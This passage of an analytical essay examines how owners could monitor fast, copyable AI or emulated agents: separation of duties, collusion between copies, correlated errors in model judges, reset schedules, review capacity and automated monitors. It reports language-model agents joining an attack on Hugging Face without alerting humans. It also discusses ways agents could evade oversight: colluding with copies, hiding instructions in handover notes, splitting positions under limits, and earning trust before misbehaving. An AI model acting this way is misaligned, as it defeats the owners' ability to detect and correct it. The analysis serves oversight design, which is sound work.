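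Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, considers this dependence the central problem. An emulation needs its owner's hardware to exist, and whoever controls the system can change or erase it. He compares this to a genie's offer to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that one man gets a device that can alter the child's mind or kill it. Accepting the offer seems permissible if everyone in that world can be relied on to act justly, and clearly wrong if people there enjoy cruelty. Chomanski concludes that the ethics of creating emulations depends largely on the institutions that protect them, and he favours several competing institutions over one central authority. For sandbox trials, an outside committee could approve the tests in advance and hear complaints from the copies, much as ethics committees oversee experiments on people.

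## Copies as monitors of one another

Audits, transcript reviews and sandbox trials all need reviewers, and an owner who can copy an agent can make them at little expense. A copy of a division head already knows the business and could check another copy's payments at any hour. But the check is of little use if both copies would make the same mistake or want the same thing.

### Separation of duties

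Companies try not to let one person both start and approve an important action. This rule, called separation of duties, means a thief needs an accomplice. The second person may also catch honest mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point.

Suppose 5 per cent of managers would approve a fraudulent payment. If an owner picks two managers independently, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If the owner instead picks one manager and makes two copies of her, there is a 5 per cent chance that she is corrupt, in which case both copies may be corrupt too.

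For copies, 5 per cent is an upper limit, because conduct depends on circumstances as well as character. One copy may deal with a supplier who offers bribes while the other never meets one. If p is the chance that each approver is corrupt and ρ is the correlation between them, the chance that both are corrupt is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5 per cent, a correlation of 0.5 gives 2.6 per cent, about ten times the figure for independent approvers.

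An owner who hires two different managers has a 9.75 per cent chance of employing at least one crook, compared with 5 per cent for an owner who hires one manager and copies her. But an honest colleague prevents a crook from paying herself, whereas a crook's copy would be her accomplice.

### Collusion between supervisor and agent

An approver can also start out honest and become corrupt, because the person she checks has a reason to pay her off. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled this with an owner, a supervisor and an agent. The agent knows how hard the job is and the owner doesn't, so the agent can profit by passing off an easy job as a hard one. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easy. She can't forge proof, but she can hide it, and the agent will share his profit with her if she does.

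Suppose the agent gains $20,000 when the owner mistakes an easy job for a hard one. He would pay the supervisor up to $20,000 to stay silent, so the owner has to offer her at least that much for proof that the job was easy. The owner then loses $20,000 whether or not she finds proof, and saves money only if she accepts a lower salary in return for the chance of a reward. In practice, bribes are awkward to pay because they must be kept secret. If this makes a $20,000 bribe worth only $12,000 to the supervisor, a reward slightly above $12,000 is enough. If she finds proof half the time, the owner's average loss on an easy job falls to about $16,000. The owner can also make collusion less attractive by reducing what the agent gains from it.

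A copy that supervises another copy might not need a bribe to collude. A supervisor who wants what the agent wants will hide evidence against the agent without being paid. Even copies who do want payment could easily agree on terms, because each can guess what the other would accept and whether she would keep her word.

The same familiarity is somewhat useful to the owner. Rauba and colleagues, writing about language-model agents that supervise other agents, distinguish hidden information, where an agent conceals what kind of agent it is, from hidden action, where it conceals what it does. A copy knows a great deal about what kind of person it is supervising, but it still needs her transcript to learn what she has seen or done since the two copies separated.

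### Who reports fraud

When everyone whose approval the rules require is involved in a fraud, someone else has to expose it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors or the US Securities and Exchange Commission did. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed many.

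Employees had good reasons to stay silent. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named whistleblower, the employee claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. In health care, where US law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

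Tips expose more known frauds than any other method, and they depend on people who have inside knowledge, someone to tell, and motives that differ from the fraudsters'. A department staffed by 400 copies of one manager has plenty of insiders but perhaps only one set of motives. Language-model agents have already shown this pattern. About 700 of 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none alerted a human.

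### Whether copies would cooperate or compete

Shulman gives a reason to expect copies to cooperate even if they don't like each other at the start. If a manager cares about all her future copies equally, but each copy cares only about itself, she would want a copy to forgo a gain of 3 that makes another lose 5. She therefore has a reason to shape her copies to care about each other, even if she began with no such feeling for her copy-siblings, Shulman's term for copies made from the same ancestor.

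Shulman argues that copies willing to be deleted for the good of the group would also be more productive, because their owner could save one when it is most alert and start a new copy from that state for each short task. An owner who buys the most productive agents might therefore get the ones most loyal to each other, which would make them poor monitors of one another.

Hanson disagrees with Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that copies doing different jobs will adapt to them and may come to want different things. Evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. He thinks contracts and property rights could achieve most of the cooperation Shulman describes at lower cost. But he accepts that a firm may staff a range of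 jobs with copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that these copies would coordinate somewhat better than other workers.

That concession covers the most important case for separation of duties. Hanson mainly objects to the idea that whole civilisations would merge into a single lineage, but a fraudulent payment needs only two copies in one office to cooperate. His point about divergence is more useful to an owner, because copies that have spent years in different jobs should monitor each other better than copies made yesterday.

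One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that whether copies cooperate depends on which values they share. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, sharing that belief won't make them cooperate. Ambition probably works the same way, because copies who all want the top job are rivals for it. Each therefore has a reason to report the others, and also to exaggerate or invent what she reports.

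Copies might keep each other's secrets simply because they reason alike. Suppose two copies each hold evidence against the other. If both keep quiet, each gains 10. If only one reports, she gains 15 and the other loses 40. If both report, each loses 25. A manager facing a stranger does better by reporting, whatever the stranger does. But a copy may assume that her twin will reach the same decision she does. She then expects either both to keep quiet or both to report, so she keeps quiet to gain 10 rather than lose 25. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since her decision doesn't cause her twin's. Sound or not, it is a problem for the owner if copies find it persuasive, which is less likely if they have different jobs and different evidence.

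Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should count AI agents by their goals. In their opening example, a home assistant starts 17 copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and it is unclear whether this makes 18 agents or one. By that standard, two copies that care only about a common goal count as one approver for separation of duties, even if they have separate passwords, while two copies that each want the top job are closer to two people.

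Arbel and colleagues also expect AI managers that control their own resources to give authority only to agents that share their goals, because other agents might take those resources. An imitated manager who could choose her own approver would have the same reason to choose a sympathetic copy, so the owner should choose the approver.

### What language models show about shared mistakes

Nobody can yet test whether emulations would collude. But developers often use one language model to judge another's work, and researchers have measured how often these judges make the same mistakes. Their results show how much a second judgment helps when there is no deliberate deception, although language models only partly imitate people.

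Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On a set of four-option questions answered by 71 of them, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

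To express what such correlation costs, researchers convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

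*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped review the Hugging Face attack after taking part in it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers about 92 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, found that the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

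| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product-data judges (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same six plus five weaker models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

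Using a monitor from another company gave little protection against shared errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker one with public weights.

### Whether judges favour their own work

A monitor from the same lineage might also judge work that resembles its own too leniently, though the evidence for this is less consistent than the evidence for shared mistakes.

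Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether computer code would pass specific tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict that failing code would pass when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97 per cent, so this ratio probably compares two fairly small error rates. Most of the other judges favoured their own code much less, and a few didn't favour it at all. In a separate test of whether models had followed instructions, using a committee of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

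Models can also be lenient toward related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older model families and found that each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. Much of the difference disappeared after adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge, which suggests that familiarity plays a large part. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, also found that judges were slightly less likely to call their own family's responses unacceptable.

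Other studies found no general favouritism. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that of 20 models, eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed almost 22,000 choices that five older models made between human-written and model-written descriptions. The models preferred their own text to other models' by an estimated 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. But every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77 per cent of the time.

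An owner should therefore worry more about shared blind spots than about vanity. However, none of these judges stood to gain from a lenient verdict, so the results provide little evidence about how an ambitious copy would treat an ally or a rival.

### Choosing monitors from another lineage

The simplest remedy is to have a copy of a different person do the checking. Emulations of two different people would start with different motives and memories. If the copies are learned imitations, the developer should also build them on different language models.

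A weak monitor with different faults can be as useful as a strong one with similar faults. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models were wrong about 11 per cent of the time and the weaker ones about 34 per cent. Given the correlations they measured, two leading models from different companies would both be wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time, and a leading model and a weaker one would both be wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time. But the weaker monitor would also disagree with correct decisions far more often, and somebody has to investigate those disagreements. A majority vote among all eleven models was 91.5 per cent accurate, compared with 93.3 per cent for a vote among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Weaker models are therefore more useful for raising objections than for outvoting better ones.

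Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to look for monitors that fail differently. They collected ordinary writing from 38 models and used file compression to measure how much each pair had in common, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They also compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The pairs with the most different writing patterns had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs. How much the models' writing differed in meaning had almost no effect.

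The method needs only the models' output, so an owner could use it without the supplier's help. But Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a panel more reliable. An owner should also plant the same false invoices for each candidate monitor and see which invoices more than one monitor misses.

### Joint inspection teams

Shulman proposed a stricter arrangement for states that distrust each other but want to enforce a treaty. Each state supplies copies from its own lineage to a joint inspection team, which runs inside open-source software that protects the inspectors from tampering. All members see the same evidence, and each can independently alert the outside world. Messages must be short and public, which makes it difficult to communicate in secret codes. The inspectors regularly return to a saved state so that they can't carry away what they learned.

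A company could use a similar team to check large payments, with one inspector from each of three lineages. If each inspector would independently stay silent about a given fraud 20 per cent of the time, all three would do so 0.8 per cent of the time. But false alarms would increase. If each inspector wrongly objected to 2 per cent of honest payments, almost 6 per cent would draw at least one objection. An objection should therefore trigger a human review instead of cancelling the payment.

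Restoring the inspectors also erases any memory of favours owed, which makes corrupt bargains harder to sustain. But an inspector who forgets everything each evening won't notice a pattern that takes months to emerge. The team could leave written notes for its successors, as long as the owner can read them too.

### Rewards for reporting

Paying copies to report each other works only if they have separate interests. Suppose a copy gains 10 from a fraud, keeps it even if caught, and faces a sanction of 40. A rival copy loses nothing from the sanction, so she will report the fraud if the reward is larger than any bribe the offender can pay. If the offender has only the 10 from the fraud, a reward of 11 is enough.

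Now suppose the two copies care only about their combined total, so a reward can't turn them against each other as it could rivals. Reporting costs them 40, so they won't do it for less. If the owner offers 45, they will report, but they can also commit frauds in order to report them, earning 15 (10 + 45 − 40) from each one.

An ambitious copy might want its reward as processor time or promotion, but this would give more control to whichever copy accuses its rivals most successfully. An imitated agent may also be able to forge evidence, which the supervisor in Tirole's model can't do. The owner should give a reward only after someone from another lineage has confirmed the report from bank records or other outside evidence.

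### Isolation between copies

Copies that can't communicate will find it harder to agree on a plan. The owner can block direct messages, assign checkers at random and hide who submitted each request. Isolation has to cover every shared system, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through an internal software store.

Random assignment also helps when rivals trade favours. Suppose two copies each gain 10 a month by approving the other's false expenses, and the arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each month. It is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, to each copy, so a reward for reporting has to exceed 100. If the owner changes the pairs every month, the arrangement is worth only 10, and the reward only has to exceed that.

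Hiding names may not be enough, because a copy could recognise its own way of writing. The owner could have other software rewrite each request in a standard style. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting two answers into one style reduced language models' preference for their own work by a third to a half. Copies of a person also share decades of memories, which they could use as a private code. They might coordinate without exchanging messages if each knows which excuse the other would find convincing.

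Copies from the same lineage can still help an owner decide where to look. The owner could start a copy from an old saved state, describe the division's controls and ask how it would get around them. If the copy names an account, a monitor from another lineage can check it. An owner should take a copy's accusation against an ally more seriously than a clean report, because a copy that shares the suspect's aims would clear her whether or not she was guilty.

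## Monitoring an agent that works faster than its overseers

A chief executive whose board meets four times a year makes three months of decisions between meetings. An imitated agent running 100 times as fast as a person would go through 25 years of experience in that time. Nobody knows how fast an emulation would run, so 100 is only an illustration, but even a much lower speed would disrupt monitoring schedules designed for people.

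| Interval | Clock time | Agent's time at a speed factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A person responds to an alarm | 10 minutes | About 17 hours |
| The office closes for the weekend | 64 hours | Almost 9 months |
| Managers hold a monthly review | 1 month | Over 8 years |
| The board meets again | 3 months | 25 years |
| The auditor returns | 1 year | 100 years |

The agent also needs no sleep. In 25 years without a break, it would work about 219,000 hours, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year roughly 110 years.

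The median fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. At a speed factor of 100, an agent does 12 months of work in under four days. How long its fraud would go undetected depends on what exposes it. A program that checks every payment would process a year's worth in those four days, so it might catch the fraud at the same stage as it would a human's. But if the fraud is exposed by a supplier who complains after waiting 60 days for her money, the agent will have done more than 16 years of work by then.

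### The share of work that people can review

A simple formula gives the share of an agent's work that people can review:

share reviewed = (reviewers × reading speed) / (agents × speed factor)

Reading speed here means how many hours of human-equivalent work a reviewer can check in one hour. Suppose 10 reviewers, each with a reading speed of 5, oversee 100 agents with a speed factor of 50. Each hour, the agents produce 5,000 hours of work and the reviewers can check 50, or 1 per cent. Checking everything would take 1,000 reviewers, or ten for every agent. If the agents run day and night while the reviewers work a 40-hour week, the share checked falls to about 0.24 per cent.

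According to Reid and colleagues, one way that systems of many agents can fail is that oversight saturates faster than humans can intervene. In this example, the backlog grows by 4,950 hours every hour, so the reviewers cannot catch up by working longer hours.

If reviewers pick 1 per cent of the work at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of seeing any particular improper payment. The sanction would have to be more than 100 times the gain to deter it, even if the reviewers recognised every improper payment they saw. But if a scheme involves 100 separate payments, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

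### Kolt's argument about speed and scale

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring capable AI agents will be expensive, particularly when they work much faster than people and on a much larger scale. Human oversight won't be enough on its own, and relying heavily on it would defeat the purpose of using the agents. AI monitors might keep up, but Kolt warns that they are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that a monitor's failure could do lasting damage if people have come to trust it. Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't penalise or prevent them.

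Checking a given amount of work costs the same however quickly the agent did it. Suppose a human manager costs $100 an hour, and a reviewer on the same pay takes 12 minutes to check each hour of her work. The check costs $20, which adds a fifth to the cost of the work. If an agent does the same work for $1, the check costs 20 times as much as the work. The total of $21 is still far less than the manager's $100, but a competitor who skips the check pays only $1. So monitoring may remain affordable while owners have a growing incentive to cut it.

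Whether monitoring can prevent harm depends partly on what counts as monitoring. Jensen and Meckling counted budget limits and operating rules as monitoring costs, and a budget limit built into software can block a payment.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading tests whether people can stop a fast system once it goes wrong. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its customers' orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

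The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. A later software change had stopped the function from tracking how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

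Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The screen they were watching showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. While the software was still trading, engineers tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

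The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the position exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within a second. No person could have enforced that limit by watching a screen, but software could have.

A 2010 SEC rule already required brokers to have such software. Their controls must be reasonably designed to stop orders from reaching the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that they complied. In 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in use, and had responded mainly by fixing that particular problem. Knight agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the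 rule.

Knight's losses support Kolt's doubts about human oversight and show why a limit should apply before a trade is made. But the software had no aims and hid nothing, so the case is evidence about reaction times, not deterrence. A copy of an ambitious manager might deliberately spread its positions across accounts to stay under each account's limit, but the rule also limits the total across accounts, which should prevent this.

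### What happened to review when code became cheap

Software companies now face work that arrives faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

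The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39 per cent | About 21 per cent |
| An AI review | About 19 per cent | About 84 per cent |

The review-share formula fits these results quite well. If each reviewer does as much as before, the share of changes reviewed should fall to 1.5/3.1, or 48 per cent, of its earlier level. The share reviewed with a written comment should then fall from 39 to 19 per cent, close to the 21 per cent that He and colleagues found. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The share that received any human review fell less because reviewers roughly doubled the number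 of changes they approved without comment. Some may have read those changes carefully, but we would also see this pattern if they were keeping up by looking less closely.

The company's code did not get noticeably worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures don't capture undiscovered defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. The developers were also presumably not trying to sneak bad code past their reviewers, as a dishonest manager would. The load on each reviewer only doubled, far short of a speed factor of 100.

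Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, which produced more code with fewer human review comments per line. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm people long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This matters for imitated agents because their work should be about as easy to understand as a human manager's. An owner who could understand any one of the agent's decisions might still not know what it did last week, because there were too many decisions to review.

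### The other assumptions

The first of the five assumptions behind corporate monitoring, that the monitor keeps pace with the agent, is false when the agent works faster than its overseers. The effects of speed on the other four vary.

The assumption that an agent can't reach its records is less safe when the agent works faster. Speed doesn't weaken the protections on a log, but it gives the agent more time to look for a way around them. If a software supplier takes 30 days to fix a known security flaw, an agent with a speed factor of 100 has more than eight years of its own time to exploit it.

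Speed by itself doesn't affect whether the monitor's interests are separate from the agent's. An auditor paid from the owner's central funds has no more reason to protect a fast agent than a slow one. But an owner who needs faster monitors may be tempted to use copies of the agent.

Sanctions may deter a fast agent less, because it experiences a longer wait before they arrive. Suppose an agent gives a future loss 2 per cent less weight for each year it expects to experience before the loss. At ordinary speed, a sanction of 40 that arrives one calendar year after the offence weighs about 39. At a speed factor of 100, the agent experiences that year as a century and the same sanction weighs about 5, which would not deter misconduct worth 10 even if detection were certain. We don't know whether an emulation would discount losses this way, and the wait might not affect a language model at all.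 An owner can avoid the problem by making some sanctions immediate, such as automatic loss of access.

The remaining assumption is that an agent's past or trial conduct predicts its conduct on the job. At high speed, this assumption fails unless the owner keeps resetting the agent to a tested state.

### Drift and resets

Suppose an owner tests an emulation of a 40-year-old division head in January and puts it to work at a speed factor of 100. By April it has the experience of a 65-year-old, and by the following January it has lived longer than any human. It may have become wiser, bored, or unwilling to let anyone else run the division. It has changed a great deal since it was tested, and nobody knows what a century of work would do to a human mind. An agent running at human speed might change just as much over 25 years, but its board would have 100 quarterly meetings in which to notice.

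A learned imitation may drift less, because ordinary work doesn't change the weights its developer set in training. Its behaviour can still shift as it accumulates notes and past conversations, though the owner can clear these. If the developer keeps training it on its own work, those weights will change too.

Shulman's remedy for drift is to regularly replace each copy with a fresh one from the tested state, but the fresh copy lacks what the old one learned. If an agent needs 2,000 hours to learn the business and the owner resets it after 20,000 hours, it spends a tenth of its time relearning. At a speed factor of 100, those 20,000 hours pass in just over eight days. Resetting it after 4,000 hours would limit drift more, but the agent would spend half its time relearning.

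Shulman suggests saving a new state once the agent has learned what a task requires, and making working copies from it. This avoids the relearning, but the new state also includes anything else that changed along the way, so the owner has to test it again. The agent's speed helps with testing, because two simulated years take only about a week of clock time. People still need office hours to judge the results. They should also compare each new state with the original and with the one before it, since a series of small changes could pass every test and add up to a large one.

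Written handover notes can preserve some of the knowledge lost in a reset. An agent with a private plan might hide instructions to its successor in the notes, so someone has to read them. The owner could limit the notes to 50 pages per reset, which a person can read in a few hours, but the agent would then have to leave out much of what it knew, such as how to calm a difficult customer.

### Slowing or pausing the agent

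The most direct response is to slow the agent down. If the owner in the earlier example wants the same 10 reviewers to cover 20 per cent of the work of 100 agents, the speed factor has to fall from 50 to

(10 × 5) / (100 × 0.2) = 2.5

An owner who slows its agents to one-twentieth of their speed gives up 95 per cent of their output. A rival who accepts 1 per cent monitoring coverage gets 20 times as much work from the same number of agents, so a company that slows down alone may not be able to compete.

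Pausing an agent delays its work less, because it can run at full speed the rest of the time. For example, the owner could let it run only while someone renews its permission every hour, so that it never does more than 100 hours of work without a person's agreement. But people may start renewing the permission without looking at what the agent has done. A pause also leaves existing commitments in place. After Knight stopped the orders, it still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. Its staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An owner should therefore decide in advance who can pause an agent and who will deal with its unfinished business.

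Bodkin and colleagues propose pausing AI research that the people responsible for it don't understand. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of research and ask those people to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it, and hold back any release that depended on it, until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

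An owner could check the oversight of an imitated manager by asking its human supervisor why it closed a plant, and pausing the agent if she can't answer. This would give supervisors a reason to keep up with the agent's decisions. But these checks would cover only a sample of decisions, and a supervisor could pass a check by sincerely repeating the agent's misleading explanation.

### Monitors that run at the same speed

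Software monitors can be as fast as the agents. If they also have a speed factor of 50 and read work five times faster than the agents produce it, 20 monitors can cover all 100 agents, adding perhaps a fifth to the computing bill. But monitors built from the same lineage or a similar model tend to miss the same things. Like the agents, a fast monitor also accumulates decades of experience and needs resets.

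Anthropic has tested an automated monitor that approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of "overeager" ones. If an agent tries to overstep its authority in five different ways, and the monitor's misses are independent, the agent has a 61 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A fast agent could make all five attempts before a person has read the first alarm. If the first alarm automatically pauses the agent, its chance of getting anything past the monitor falls to 17 per cent.

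Automatic pauses also create work for overseers. If 100 agents with a speed factor of 50 each take 60 actions per hour of their own time, together they take 300,000 actions per hour of real time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, overseers would have to deal with 1,200 mistaken pauses an hour.

Fast monitors may therefore help human reviewers less than their speed suggests. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Those who used AI to review code didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. AI review may still have helped them, because the developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to use it. Developers found it more helpful when their company properly supported reviewing and when authors checked their code more before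 submitting it. An owner could similarly require a fast agent to submit fewer, shorter proposals with the evidence attached, since the agent has far more time to prepare them than people have to read them.

### Approval before irreversible acts

People don't need to approve everything if most mistakes can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and AI agents. Only 0.8 per cent of the agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. If that share applied to the 300,000 actions an hour in the previous example, 2,400 would need approval. At two minutes each, those approvals would require 80 people, compared with 10,000 to approve everything.

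The share would probably be higher for a manager, because about half the actions in Anthropic's study were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A signed contract or a dismissal is much harder to take back.

Approvers may also become less careful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Some of this trust is presumably justified, but an agent that wants to misbehave later has good reason to earn it first.

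This kind of approval works poorly against empire-building, because the individual steps usually look reversible. An owner can withdraw access to a database in seconds. But if an agent has spent 25 years of its own time making every department depend on that access, withdrawing it could bring the company to a halt. The owner should therefore also require approval when a running total, such as the number of systems the agent can open or the number of copies it has started, passes a limit.

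### Relying on slow outsiders

Much of a manager's work depends on people who won't speed up. Suppose a tenth of the time a job takes a human consists of waiting for suppliers, customers and officials. An agent with a speed factor of 100 can shrink the other nine tenths but not the waiting, so it finishes only about nine times as fast:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

This delay requires no extra monitoring by the owner, and it gives outsiders time to notice that something is wrong. But the agent can also use the delay to prepare. If a supplier takes a day to answer an email, the agent has the equivalent of 100 days to plan its reply.

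The protection disappears when the other party is also software. Knight's trades went through at an average of about 1,500 a second. An imitated empire-builder would mostly want processor time, access rights and copies of itself, all of which software can supply immediately. An owner could add a delay, for instance by holding every request for more processors for a day, but the agent would then be slow to respond when the business suddenly needed them.

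Courts and regulators are slower still, and they usually act after the harm. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that these institutions alone can't keep up with AI agents. They propose registering every agent to a legally responsible person or company, and having software check each act against the relevant contracts and laws as it happens. They list testing the proposal empirically among the open questions. Such checks should work best for precise rules, such as a spending limit. It would be much harder to write a rule for whether an acquisition served the shareholders.

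A court can consider that question, even if it takes two years and the agent has gone through the equivalent of 200 by then. The judgment may mean little to the agent, but the companies that supply and use it still operate in ordinary time. If they expect to pay for the damage, they have a reason to install faster checks beforehand.
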